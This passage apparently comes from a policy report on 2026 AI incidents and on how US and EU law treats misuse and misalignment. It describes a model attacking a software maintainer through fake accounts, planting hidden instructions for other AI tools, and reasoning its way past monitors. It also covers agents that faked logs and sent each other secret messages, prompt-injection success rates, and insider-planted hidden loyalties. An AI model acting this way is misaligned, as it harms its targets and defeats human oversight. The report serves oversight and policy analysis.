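Järviniemi and colleagues also examined how the models justified their conclusions. Mythos 5 often took a file of instructions for AI coding tools as a sign that the maintainer was an AI, although many human programmers keep such files. The researchers listed 15 kinds of clearly invalid argument, all supporting the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated, and Mythos 5 used them more than any other model tested. The researchers call this "motivated reasoning", meaning that the model favours whichever conclusion lets it carry on with its task.

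This makes monitoring harder, because a monitor that reads a model's reasoning may find a calm explanation of why the target is fictional and let the attack proceed. Järviniemi and colleagues report that, after an earlier incident, Anthropic thought its after-the-fact monitor would probably have missed Mythos 5's conduct for this reason.

### Would other models do the same?

Järviniemi and colleagues built 100 simulated scenarios around hacking exercises to test whether the behaviour was specific to one incident. The table shows how often each model tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider, and the main reason models gave for not going through with an attack.

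| Model | Tried to deliver malicious code | Main reason for not going ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
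| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

The two zeros at the bottom have different explanations. Opus 5.5 held back mostly because it considered an attack wrong or outside its task, and GPT-5.5 mostly because it expected an attack to be difficult. A more capable model that reasoned as GPT-5.5 did might attack.

Astra's result is hard to interpret because Astra said in 89% of its runs that its tool results were fabricated, and it may behave differently when it believes they are real. The newer Claude models have the opposite problem, since they may have behaved well because they suspected a test of their alignment. They suspected one much more often than Mythos 5, which raised that possibility in only 2% of runs. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether better training or awareness of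 the test explains the improvement. Järviniemi and colleagues say they can't confidently credit the training.

They advise evaluators to treat bad behaviour as important evidence even if the model says it is in a simulation. Mythos 5 made this claim in July about a real person.

A model can also receive false information about where it is. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which Claude models got into outside companies' systems during hacking tests. Their instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected the models to the real internet. The "mistake" label is therefore at least more plausible for them than for Mythos 5 at AISI, depending on what they noticed during the tests.

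Anthropic found three of the four cases in a search of about 141,000 transcripts. It didn't find the fourth, from January 2026, until August, because the first search had missed some of the tests with internet access. It then searched roughly 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious. An honest tester can therefore fail to notice for months that a model has broken into someone's systems.

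### Who catches an honest user's agent

An identity check would have approved AISI because it is a government tester. The misuse classifiers might have blocked some of Mythos 5's actions, but AISI had permission to switch them off. General network monitoring raised the alarm on 28 July, three days after the first unsanctioned action, and AISI stopped the tests within an hour. Before that, the maintainer was the main protection. A member of the public who was suspicious of the code also limited the damage by opening it only in an isolated environment.

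AISI has since tightened its rules on internet access, is introducing live monitoring, and now checks that agents can solve each exercise as intended. Customers need similar protection. AISI stressed that its configuration was not on sale, but iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* notes that invited customers got Mythos 5 without the safety classifiers built into Fable 5. A vetted security team that connected it to the internet would have had a set-up fairly similar to AISI's and depended largely on the model's own restraint.

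### When a stranger's text takes over an agent

Safeguards against misuse focus on the wrong person in a prompt injection, such as when the office worker's agent reads a hidden instruction on a web page. The stranger who planted the instruction may have no account to ban, and the developer would punish the victim by suspending the account involved.

Misalignment describes a hijacked agent little better than misuse does. The agent may have no aims beyond following instructions, and it follows one from somebody it should have ignored. Testers could watch it for thousands of sessions with honest users and clean web pages without seeing any harm. Making it better at following instructions wouldn't help unless it also learned whose instructions to follow.

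Capability thresholds also miss much of the danger from hijacked agents. The harm a hijacker can do depends more on what the agent can access than on what the model knows about hacking or biology. Even a fairly weak model could do damage if it has permission to read customer records and send email. The frameworks of OpenAI, Google and Anthropic tie most of their safeguards to a model's capabilities, but the customer largely determines how harmful a hijacking can be by setting the agent's permissions.

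In Anthropic's tests of Fable 5.1 on coding tasks, with probes for planted instructions switched on, 2.05% of an automated attacker's attempts succeeded, and it got through at least once in 18 of the 40 scenarios. If each of its 200 attempts per scenario had had the same 2.05% chance of success, it would have got through at least once in about 39 of the 40:

- Chance that all 200 attempts fail: (1 − 0.0205)^200 ≈ 1.6%.
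- Expected scenarios with at least one success: 40 × (1 − 0.016) ≈ 39.

The weaknesses were concentrated in certain tasks. About 4.6% of attempts succeeded in the 18 scenarios where the attacker got through, and none succeeded in the other 22. An average rate is a poor guide to a particular company's risk, because its agents may do mostly the vulnerable kind of work or none of it.

A stranger would usually succeed less often than this trained attacker, but the stranger doesn't have to choose a victim. If 1,000 agents visit a page with planted text that works on 2% of them, the text hijacks about 20.

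Probes help, but human approval and limits on permissions probably protect the office worker better. Google says it may handle untrusted inputs in closed-off environments at the security level it recommends for dangerous models. That would protect Google's own model weights, but a customer's records need similar protection on the customer's side.

The attempted hijacking in the AISI incident had no human attacker. Mythos 5 left hidden instructions where it expected other people's AI tools to find and follow them. If one of those tools had followed them, its user would have been innocent, and so would everyone at AISI and Anthropic. The company responsible for the tool would have needed defences against planted text, even though the attack came from a misaligned model it did not control.

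One agent in the AISI test also left public messages offering to work with others on the same exercise, and later agents used the accounts and materials it left behind. This shows that text written by one agent can spread its misconduct to others, as the message board did in the Hugging Face intrusion. The later agents were not hijacked, however, because they already had the same goal.

### Employees with more access than any customer

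An employee of an AI company may be able to use a less restricted version of the model and to change the model itself, both of which are difficult for a customer. He could, for instance, train a hidden loyalty into the model, so that it serves him or an outside group while appearing to work normally for everyone else.

Google considers its baseline controls, such as background checks and access restrictions, enough for now to guard against insiders misusing the abilities on its misuse list. That list covers weapons, cyberattacks and manipulation.

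A rough calculation partly supports this view. Suppose one person in a million would use a model to attempt mass murder. A product with 500 million users would have about 500 such users, while about one in 200 companies with a staff of 5,000 would employ such a person. Background checks should reduce the number of such employees further. But staff are not a random sample, because a spy may apply for a job to get access. One employee can also do more damage than most customers.

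Google asks for more to protect the model itself. For every critical level on the misuse list, it recommends a security standard that may include a dedicated insider-risk team and checks of the training data for tampering. At its first critical level for AI research, it may add measures that prevent any one person from getting access alone. These steps could stop an employee from stealing or altering a model, but they do much less to stop one who is allowed to use an unrestricted model from asking it to plan a cyberattack.

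Google's assessment includes insider misuse again at the AI research levels, where the company checks high-risk internal deployments and may consider misuse as well as misalignment. The internal safeguards against an employee who intends to launch a cyberattack depend on which threshold the model has reached, even though the employee's intent is the same at each threshold.

### Should the rules cover the chief executive?

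At its threshold for automated research, Anthropic recommends protection even against malicious insiders with the highest access. It notes that internal tools often have fewer restrictions than products, and that an insider may be able to modify a model without permission. It expects that developers will need an internal usage policy, and controls or monitoring that make the policy hard for anyone to get around, "up to and including the company's CEO".

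The two companies disagree less than this suggests. Google is confident in baseline controls for weapons, hacking and manipulation, while Anthropic's recommendation covers automated research. Neither of Anthropic's two rows on biological and chemical weapons mentions malicious employees. Anthropic's commitment to follow the recommendation also applies only when it can be confident that other relevant developers are following it too.

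Their answers differ because they have different insiders in mind. Background checks and access restrictions, which managers apply to staff, may well be enough against a laboratory technician with a grudge. But a chief executive can grant himself access, order an exception or replace anyone who objects. If he wanted a model secretly loyal to him, he could present the work as an ordinary research project. Anthropic is right that controls on staff leave this gap, and a company can hardly close it with rules its chief executive can waive.

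Anthropic's plan covers part of the problem. The AI systems that search its development logs for suspicious conduct are also meant to flag training that departs from the constitution, the public document describing how its models should behave. At least one outside reviewer would examine the published findings. But if someone had already tampered with the model that searches the logs, it might miss the evidence against that person. The outside reviewer would also need to see enough of the original records to notice that something was missing.

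A tampered model looks misaligned to a customer, because it does something the customer didn't want, but it looks like a crime by an employee to an investigator who finds the altered training data. If the chief executive ordered the change, it is unclear whether the harm went against "the developer's" wishes, so DeepMind's definitions may not cover it at all. Anthropic avoids this difficulty by covering both deliberate and accidental training.

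Bad behaviour is harder to detect through testing when someone has planned it. An audit of ordinary tasks can easily miss behaviour that appears only after a secret signal, and the employee who trained the model to respond to that signal may know which tests it has to pass. Checks of training data and records of who changed what are more likely to find the cause. These are mainly security measures, so a team concerned only with the model's behaviour might leave them to someone else.

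### The four cases side by side

| Case | Who intended the harm | Safeguard most likely to act | What remains uncovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| A criminal or spy gives an order and the model does most of the work | The person, at least in general terms | Classifiers and account monitoring; possibly an identity check | The model's own choices between approvals; the same person using an open-weight model |
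| An authorised user sets a legitimate task and the model goes too far | Nobody | Limits on internet access and live monitoring of the model's actions | Vetted users whose model runs without classifiers; monitors that accept the model's excuses |
| A stranger's planted text redirects an innocent user's agent | The stranger, or nobody if another model planted the text | Probes for planted instructions, narrow permissions and human approval | Agents below every capability threshold that have access to sensitive data |
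| Someone inside the company misuses or tampers with a model | The insider | Access restrictions, checks of training data and logs of changes | Permitted use of unrestricted models; executives who can override the controls; hidden aims that appear only on a signal |

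## United States law: California, New York and federal proposals

California and New York don't use the words "misuse" and "misalignment" in their laws on frontier AI, the most advanced general-purpose models. Their definition of catastrophic risk depends instead on what the model did and how closely people supervised it. It therefore covers a huge cyberattack that a model carries out on its own, but not the same attack if the model helps hackers who direct it closely.

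California acted first, when Governor Gavin Newsom signed Senate Bill 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in September 2025. It took effect on 1 January 2026. According to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), the law applies to anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 computing operations. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million have extra duties, chiefly to publish a safety framework and follow it.

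### Three routes to a catastrophe

SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's work with a frontier model will materially contribute to a very large harm. The harm must be death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. The model must also do one of three things in that incident:

- Weapons help: it gives expert-level assistance in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.
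- Autonomous crime: it carries out a cyberattack, or something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, with "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision".
- Evasion: it evades the control of its developer or user.

Weapons help belongs on the misuse side, because a person has to receive it and usually intends to build the weapon. SB 53 excludes information that is already public in a similar form, but only if the other source is not itself a foundation model (a general-purpose AI model). Google's framework is more lenient. If a user could get the same answer from a rival's chatbot, Google may count that in its own model's favour, but it would not be enough for California's exclusion to apply.

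Evasion is mostly a misalignment problem, but SB 53 doesn't define "evading". The word could also cover an agent that follows instructions planted by a third party instead of its user's, or a model that is no longer under its developer's control because a user jailbroke it.

SB 53's autonomous crime clause fits neither misuse nor misalignment, because it depends on human supervision rather than intent. If the potential damage is large enough, it covers both the agent that broke into a supplier's network to find the price of gloves and an agent that a criminal orders to steal records for sale and then leaves unsupervised. If the criminal supervises the agent and approves the important steps, the clause no longer applies, and neither of the others clearly does. An attack that people direct could therefore do $5 billion of damage without being a catastrophic risk under SB 53, although such attacks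 are a main reason why OpenAI and Google have cyber thresholds.

The legislature seems to have been concerned about human hackers too. Its findings mention catastrophic risks "from both malicious uses and malfunctions", including AI-enabled hacking. The International AI Safety Report groups risks in a similar way. A court might use the findings to interpret a vague word such as "meaningful", but it couldn't easily use them to remove the supervision test.

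### Four kinds of reportable incident

Developers must report a "critical safety incident" to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services. The four kinds of incident differ widely in how much harm must occur before one qualifies.

| Kind of incident | Side of the split | Harm required |
|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised access to, modification of or removal of a model's weights | Mostly misuse, by a thief or insider; possibly also a model that copies itself out | Death or bodily injury |
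| Harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised | Either, depending on the route | On a strict reading, more than 50 people dead or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in damage |
| Loss of control of a model | Misalignment | Death or bodily injury |
| A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to elicit that behaviour | Misalignment | None, but the conduct must demonstrate a materially increased catastrophic risk |

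This makes the reporting duty stricter for misalignment than for misuse. Suppose terrorists use a model's advice to make a chemical weapon and kill ten people. They stole no weights, and the model stayed under control and deceived nobody. On a strict reading, the developer has nothing to report, because ten deaths are too few for a catastrophic risk to have materialised. Yet the developer would have to report a single injury caused by a model that nobody could control. A looser reading, which the wording doesn't rule out, would count any harm that came from a risk of catastrophic size.

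Under SB 53, a frontier developer has 15 days to report a critical safety incident after discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer has 24 hours to tell the police or another suitable authority. The shorter deadline applies only to events that already count as critical safety incidents, so it doesn't extend the duty to near misses. Smaller frontier developers have to report too, but the law provides civil penalties only for large ones.

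Both developers and members of the public can submit reports. The state must ask them whether the incident involved internal use of a model, but it doesn't have to ask whether anyone intended the harm. The office's annual summaries, which begin in 2027, could therefore separate internal incidents from external ones without separating misuse from misalignment.

### Duties that apply inside the company

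SB 53 also covers models that a company uses only internally. A large developer's framework must describe how the developer reviews risks before using a model extensively inside the company and how it protects unreleased weights from insiders and outsiders. The framework must also cover catastrophic risk from internal use, "including risks resulting from a frontier model circumventing oversight mechanisms".

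That phrase singles out misalignment, but the word "including" means it can also cover misuse by staff. An employee who uses an unrestricted model to help make a nerve agent creates a catastrophic risk from internal use, and Google's framework requires no deployment mitigations against this. Google could probably still comply with SB 53 by describing its background checks and access restrictions. The law requires large developers to describe their approach and follow it, but sets no minimum standard for the safeguards.

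Large developers must also send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, either every three months or on another reasonable schedule they choose (Cal OES, *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*). The summaries are exempt from the state's public records law.

A developer has to publish a report on a model's risks only when it deploys the model, meaning that it makes the model available to a third party for something other than development or evaluation. OpenAI therefore never had to publish one for the unreleased research model behind most of the Hugging Face intrusion.

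Employees can sometimes report a danger before their company has to. SB 53 protects staff who tell the attorney general, a federal authority or a responsible manager about a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, even if nobody has been hurt. But this protection covers only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. A researcher with other duties who noticed agents using a secret message board might have to rely on California's general whistleblower law.

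### A cyberattack that people direct

Anthropic discovered the Chinese espionage campaign in September 2025, before SB 53 took effect, but the case still shows how the law defines risk. The campaign could meet that definition only as autonomous crime, because the spies weren't seeking a weapon and the model didn't escape their control.

The attack probably falls outside the clause, which requires the absence of meaningful oversight, intervention and supervision, so the presence of any one of them is enough to exclude an attack. The spies approved the key decisions, which looks like meaningful intervention, though their reviews may have been too brief to count. The same crime would meet the definition if the attackers approved few enough decisions, but SB 53 doesn't specify how few.

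Anthropic would not have had to report the campaign even if SB 53 had been in force. The campaign caused no known death or injury, and there was no sign of damage close to $1 billion. The spies deceived the model while using the product, but they did not access the model's weights, and the model did not deceive Anthropic.

In August 2026, an Anthropic employee described the campaign to state legislators. She contrasted it with the company's own test failures, where "there's no attacker at all" (CalMatters' hearing transcript, *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection*, 2026). SB 53 did not require a report in either case.

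### An intrusion that injures nobody

The Hugging Face intrusion fits the risk definition much better. OpenAI's agents carried out an unsupervised cyberattack and evaded their developer's control. The definition covers risks from developing and using a model as well as from deploying it, so it applies even though this happened in a test. The damage was far too small for a catastrophe, but the definition is about what could foreseeably happen. OpenAI therefore has to consider the intrusion as evidence when it assesses catastrophic risk.

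At the August hearing, Jonathan Snow of the Office of Emergency Services said that the intrusion "did not meet the threshold" for OpenAI to have to report it, according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. That is clearly right for three of the four kinds of incident, since nobody died or suffered a physical injury and the damage was far below $1 billion.

The deception trigger is less clear. It contains SB 53's only exclusion for safety evaluations, which covers only tests designed to elicit deception of the developer. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reports that the law expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running, but ExploitGym tests whether models can hack, not whether they deceive their developer.

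There was also evidence of deception. Mission Local, citing the outside investigation, reports that the agents left each other secret messages and faked parts of their activity logs. OpenAI could argue that the deception was aimed at a scoring program rather than at the company's controls or monitoring, or that the agents' conduct didn't demonstrate a materially increased catastrophic risk. The second argument became harder to make after 26 August, when the company called the incident a warning shot about possible loss of control.

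Snow gave his view on 10 August, before OpenAI and the outside investigators published their findings. In September his office told Mission Local that SB 53 "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable". That statement is true but doesn't answer the question about deception.

Legislators gave the deception trigger little attention in their summaries of the Act. The California State Assembly's background paper for the hearing, *Frontier Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Cybersecurity* (2026), lists incidents that cause death, bodily injury or more than $1 billion in damage, but leaves out deception, the one kind that requires no harm. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the privacy committee, said the Act left "gaping holes" and described loss of control as if it had to threaten 50 people, though one injury is enough to make it reportable. Her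 main complaint still holds, because a cyberattack can do serious damage without physically hurting anyone.

She also asked who should be liable when a model does something that would be a crime if a person did it. OpenAI's witness said he couldn't give "a categorical legal or policy classification" while the investigation continued. He added that "loss of control" has both technical and legal meanings, which depend partly on whether the model was pursuing its assigned objective and whether people could contain it.

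The other incidents of 2026 show two more limits. During the UK AI Security Institute's test, Mythos 5 used fake accounts that deceived a software maintainer and the public. The deception trigger covers only deception of the developer, so those accounts alone would not require a report. Anthropic's witness said that one of the models in the company's own test failures was not a frontier model. SB 53 encourages but doesn't require developers to report incidents with non-frontier models. The witness suggested that the state consider lowering the computing threshold.

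### Other laws, and attempts to fix this one

State law could still apply to OpenAI even without a reporting duty. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, announced an investigation. In a letter dated 3 August, the Iowa Attorney General (2026) and the attorneys general of 14 other states told OpenAI that it might have violated state and federal law, including consumer-protection and privacy statutes. They demanded that it preserve its records and protect whistleblowers.

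In their letter, the attorneys general complained that OpenAI ran a dangerous product without reasonable controls. That complaint barely depends on whether the models were misaligned, and it would be much the same if a criminal had exploited the missing controls. The attorneys general also asked OpenAI to stop all internal evaluations that prompt models to attempt advanced hacking until it could show that it ran them responsibly. Stopping them would reduce the risk from misaligned models under test, but OpenAI would also know less about what its models could do for a criminal.

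Criminal law depends much more on a person's state of mind. No person had decided to carry out this intrusion, but Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risks, told KQED that a foreign state responsible for the same intrusion would probably have violated the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal hacking law.

Some critics blame Newsom's 2024 veto of an earlier bill, SB 1047, which would have required outside audits and a way to shut models down. The bill's sponsor, State Senator Scott Wiener, believes it would have covered the intrusion. Newsom's office replied that the state had designed SB 53 to be updated. But in the Act's annual review, the state's Department of Technology only has to recommend changes to the definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer", which determine who must comply. The review doesn't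 have to cover the definition of a reportable incident.

The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* reports that OpenAI has also called for a stronger law. Fortune quotes the head of another AI company, who warned that smaller competitors might struggle to pay for the safeguards OpenAI could already afford. According to the Washington Examiner's *OpenAI backs slew of California AI bills while calling for national regulation*, OpenAI supported four more California bills. Two concerned independent safety assessments and standards for AI auditors, which could help with either misuse or misalignment. Another bill on screening against biological threats was aimed at misuse.

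In November, researchers were still concerned about the gap in reporting. Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026) describe SB 53 in *Trust but Verify* as a way to collect evidence for later policy, and write that California will need to ensure that the government receives enough information about serious incidents. If the state hears about misuse only after a catastrophe, it will have little evidence about the smaller attacks that came before.

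### How SB 53 makes a company's own rules enforceable

A large developer that doesn't follow its own framework violates SB 53, and the attorney general can ask a court for a penalty of up to $1 million per violation. That is at most 0.2% of annual revenue for any company large enough to be subject to it. Though small, the penalty gives legal force to the way a company sorts its risks. If its framework requires safeguards against misalignment for internal use, the company can be penalized for leaving them out.

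The Midas Project made this argument about GPT-5.3-Codex in February. As Fortune noted, SB 53 also prohibits misleading statements about compliance. It exempts reasonable statements made in good faith, so the ambiguity of OpenAI's wording could help the company defend what it said about its safeguards. The exemption doesn't cover a failure to follow the framework, so on that charge OpenAI would need to persuade a court that its reading of the clause was correct.

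A similar claim may be harder to bring now. In May, OpenAI published its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it designates as its framework under California law. It keeps the older Preparedness Framework for its own approach, including practices that "go beyond current legal requirements". The disputed clause on misalignment safeguards is in the Preparedness Framework, and the new document has no equivalent. If the designation holds, OpenAI could break the clause without violating SB 53's requirement that it follow its designated framework. A critic could reply that OpenAI says the two documents together describe its practices, and that a false statement about how it manages catastrophic risk would still be illegal.

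OpenAI also redistributed California's three routes among its own categories:

| Type of risk | In SB 53 | OpenAI's category |
|---|---|---|
| Expert help with a weapon | Weapons help | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear |
| A cyberattack by an unsupervised model | Autonomous crime | Cyber offense |
| Murder, assault, extortion or theft by an unsupervised model | Autonomous crime | Loss of control |
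| Evading a developer or user | Evasion | Loss of control |
| A cyberattack that people direct | Not covered | Cyber offense |
| Large-scale manipulation | Not covered as such | Harmful manipulation |

OpenAI therefore groups an unsupervised cyberattack by an AI agent with the work of human hackers, but an unsupervised theft with models that escape control. If a criminal tells an agent to steal money and leaves it to work alone, the theft counts as loss of control even though the agent does what the criminal wanted. This case doesn't fit OpenAI's main definition of loss of control, which is the inability to direct, modify or shut down a model. It counts because OpenAI added California's list of crimes to the definition.

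This has had little effect on testing so far. OpenAI's tiers for loss of control measure how well a model works alone and hides what it does. A model reaches the second of three tiers when it can do expert-level work and reliably evade monitoring. None of the tiers measures a tendency to steal or extort. OpenAI calls the tiers exploratory, except those related to self-improvement.

The categories matter more for internal use. OpenAI applies the new framework to models it has released, and "in some cases internally with respect to risks resulting from circumventing oversight mechanisms". In SB 53, such circumvention is only one example of internal risk. An employee could use a model to plan a chemical attack without the model circumventing oversight, so OpenAI's description of its internal coverage looks narrower than the statute.

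OpenAI's legal document covers smaller disasters than its Preparedness Framework does. It uses California's threshold of 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage, far below the framework's bar for severe harm. An attack that killed 100 people could count as catastrophic under the law but be too small for the framework.

### New York's RAISE Act

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 on the condition that legislators bring it closer to California's law. She signed the amended version on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, a law firm's summary.

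The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) copies California's definitions of catastrophic risk and critical safety incident almost word for word. It therefore has the same gap for cyberattacks that people direct and the same uncertainty about deception in tests. New York's legislators left out California's reference to malicious uses and malfunctions, so their findings are even less useful for separating misuse from misalignment. The main differences are in timing and enforcement.

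| | California | New York |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reporting deadline | 15 days after discovering the incident | 72 hours after determining that one occurred, or after learning enough to reasonably believe it |
| Imminent danger to life | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| Summaries of internal risk | Every three months, or on a reasonable schedule the developer sets | Every three months, or on a schedule the state office accepts |
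| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for the first violation, $3 million for each later one |
| Whistleblower protection in the act | Yes | No |

If the Hugging Face intrusion had been reportable, OpenAI would have had to report it by 4 August under California's rule and by 23 July under New York's. Both deadlines count from 20 July, when OpenAI linked the attack to its agents.

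When the deadline starts may matter more than how long it is. In New York, the 72 hours can begin when a developer learns enough facts, even if it hasn't yet decided what they amount to. Before the Hugging Face intrusion, OpenAI's teams had not combined their separate warnings. New York's wording makes that a weaker excuse for late reporting, though the act doesn't settle when one team's knowledge counts as the company's.

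New York also preserves a developer's right to argue that "another person, entity, or factor" was responsible for a harm. Classifying an attack as misuse could therefore help a company, because it could blame the criminal. If nobody ordered the attack, the company would have to blame something else, such as a contractor's faulty network settings. A court wouldn't have to accept the company's argument in either case.

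A new office in New York's Department of Financial Services will administer the act. It can add reporting and publication requirements by regulation, including requirements for information after an incident, so it could fill some gaps without new legislation. Large developers must register with the office and help pay for its work. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* notes that New York's law exempts academic institutions and covers only models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in the state. California's law does not expressly include either limit.

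Illinois has since enacted a frontier AI law. The think tank AEI compares the three states' laws in *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) and finds that they all focus on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting.

### Federal proposals and the future of the state laws

The United States still had no comprehensive federal law on AI in September 2026, as Mission Local noted, but Congress could undo much of what the states have done. SB 53 doesn't apply where federal law preempts (overrides) it.

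In December 2025, President Trump signed an executive order aimed at state AI laws. An executive order can't repeal a state statute, but Congress can override one. AI Law Wiki's *News April 22 2026* (2026) links Senator Marsha Blackburn's proposed TRUMP AMERICA AI Act with preemption provisions intended to give developers regulatory certainty. If Congress overrode the state laws without replacing them, developers would no longer face a state reporting deadline or have a state-law duty to follow their own frameworks. That duty currently makes many promises about misalignment enforceable.

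Laws in California and New York allow each state to accept a federal reporting standard in place of its own if the federal one is at least substantially equivalent. A developer that chooses the federal standard but fails to meet it still violates state law. New York also requires the developer to send the state a copy of each federal report.

Federal proposals start from different views of the problem. Representative Ro Khanna told Mission Local that he wants a federal AI Safety Institute to regulate reinforcement learning, which he blames for the OpenAI incident. That would address one source of misalignment but do little to stop a criminal from misusing an aligned model. Senator Bernie Sanders has called for a pause in AI development, which would limit new dangers from both misuse and misalignment but leave existing models in use.

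OpenAI wants mandatory national regulation based on what models can do, with common testing, independent assessment, stronger cybersecurity and clear rules for reporting incidents. A capability test could cover a model that can break into a well-defended company, whether or not a person tells it to. But if Congress copied California's conditions for reporting incidents, a developer could still conclude it had no duty to report an intrusion like the one at Hugging Face.

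## The European Union's rules for the most capable models

Under the European Union's AI Act, the developer of a very capable model must address the risk of a large cyberattack whether a criminal directs it or the model starts it alone. The Act uses one broad category, systemic risk, rather than sorting risks by who intended the harm or by how closely people supervised the model, as California does. The definition in the Future of Life Institute's *Article 55*, an online copy of the main provision, covers risks that are specific to the most advanced general-purpose models, significantly affect the EU market and can spread at scale. The market effect can come from a model's wide reach or from actual or foreseeable harm to health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole.

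### What the Act requires

The Act presumes that a general-purpose model carries systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations, a tenth of California's threshold. Article 55 gives the developers of such models four duties:

- test the model;
- assess and reduce systemic risks;
- keep track of serious incidents and report them without undue delay to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that enforces these rules;
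- protect the model and the hardware it runs on against cyberattack.

The second duty covers risks from "the development, the placing on the market, or the use" of a model, as quoted in the law firm Mishcon de Reya's *Article 55*. The duty does not distinguish between honest and criminal use.

These duties took effect on 2 August 2025, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). A voluntary code sets out the details, and independent experts drafted its Safety and Security chapter for the Commission. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) describes the Code as a guide for showing compliance, but says that following it is not conclusive evidence of compliance. A developer can also comply in another way. The drafters assumed that only about 5 to 15 companies would have to follow the rules on systemic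 risk.

### Four risks that every signatory must assess

The full text in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* lists four risks that every signatory has to assess:

- Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear: the model enables an attack or an accident, for instance by making a weapon much easier for malicious people to obtain.
- Loss of control: possible causes include misalignment, deception, self-replication and power-seeking.
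- Cyber offence: the model enables large-scale, sophisticated cyberattacks, for instance by finding vulnerabilities and writing exploits automatically.
- Harmful manipulation: the model enables someone to distort the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or powerful decision-makers.

The word "enables" makes weapons, cyberattacks and manipulation sound like misuse, and loss of control is mostly about misalignment, so the names of the risks still resemble the companies' split between the two. Signatories must also look for systemic risks outside the list, such as major accidents or concentration of power.

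A company must cover all four risks, even if its own framework omits some of them. Anthropic's policy table omits cyberattacks and manipulation, and OpenAI's Preparedness Framework omits persuasion. As signatories, both still need measurable risk tiers for the omitted subjects, including at least one tier that the model hasn't reached.

OpenAI's public summary for the Code contains risk tiers for weapons, cyber offence and loss of control. For manipulation, OpenAI writes only that its approach is exploratory and that monitoring after release may work better than testing beforehand. The AI Office can read the full, unredacted version, which may contain more. If it doesn't, OpenAI seems to fall short, because the Code allows a company to replace tiers with other criteria only for risks other than these four.

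### One process for all four

A signatory takes each risk through the same steps, at least before it puts a model on the market:

1. Identify the risk and write scenarios in which it could happen.
2. Analyse it by gathering outside information, testing the model, working out how the harm could come about, and estimating its probability and severity.
3. Decide whether the risk is acceptable, with a safety margin for weak tests and for safeguards that might fail.
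4. If it isn't acceptable, add safeguards or hold the model back, then assess the risk again.
5. Report to the AI Office, with the test results, random samples of what the model did in them, and the reasons for going ahead.

The Code's signatories identify risks using a single list of possible sources, which contains 14 capabilities, 10 propensities, and 13 "affordances" and other conditions, such as the tools a model can reach. All three groups could contribute to a case like that of the office worker's agent that broke into a supplier's network. The agent's hacking skill is a capability. Its readiness to break in is a propensity listed as "lawlessness", which means acting without reasonable regard for legal duties or other people's protected interests. Its access to tools and the lack of human oversight are conditions. The conditions also include the number and motivation of people who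 might misuse the model, so the criminal customer belongs in the same assessment.

This reduces what a company can gain by choosing one label over the other. Google's framework doesn't require deployment mitigations inside the company for risks classified as misuse. Under the Code, a signatory may keep developing, selling or using a model only if it has judged the risks acceptable, whatever their source. It could still conclude that background checks on staff are enough, but it would have to justify that conclusion rather than rely on the misuse label.

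The tiers treat misuse and misalignment less evenly. Signatories must define them by capability and may add propensities. Two models with equal hacking skill could therefore be in the same tier even if only one of them breaks into systems unprompted. The probability estimate should reflect this difference, but only if the company has tested for it.

### Does a cyber risk need two analyses?

The Code does not expressly require a company to analyse a cyberattack separately as a user's act and as the model's own. The scenarios have to be "appropriate", and the tests may examine capabilities, propensities, affordances "and/or" effects. A company that wanted to do the minimum could write scenarios only about human hackers and justify this by citing the word "enabling".

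The testing rules make that difficult to defend. Testers must draw out at least as much capability from the model as the relevant misuse actors could, which covers the criminal. They must also match the tools and set-up that the company expects in ordinary use, which covers the office worker. After release, the company generally has to give outside evaluators free access to the model's written reasoning and to a version with the fewest safeguards, which helps with both kinds of test.

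Signatories also have to consider serious incidents and near misses involving their own or similar models. Since July 2026, these have included the break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents, which nobody had ordered. A company with a comparable model would need a good reason to leave out that scenario. It could analyse the scenario under loss of control instead of cyber offence, since both follow the same process, but the teams working on these two risks might each assume the other had done the analysis.

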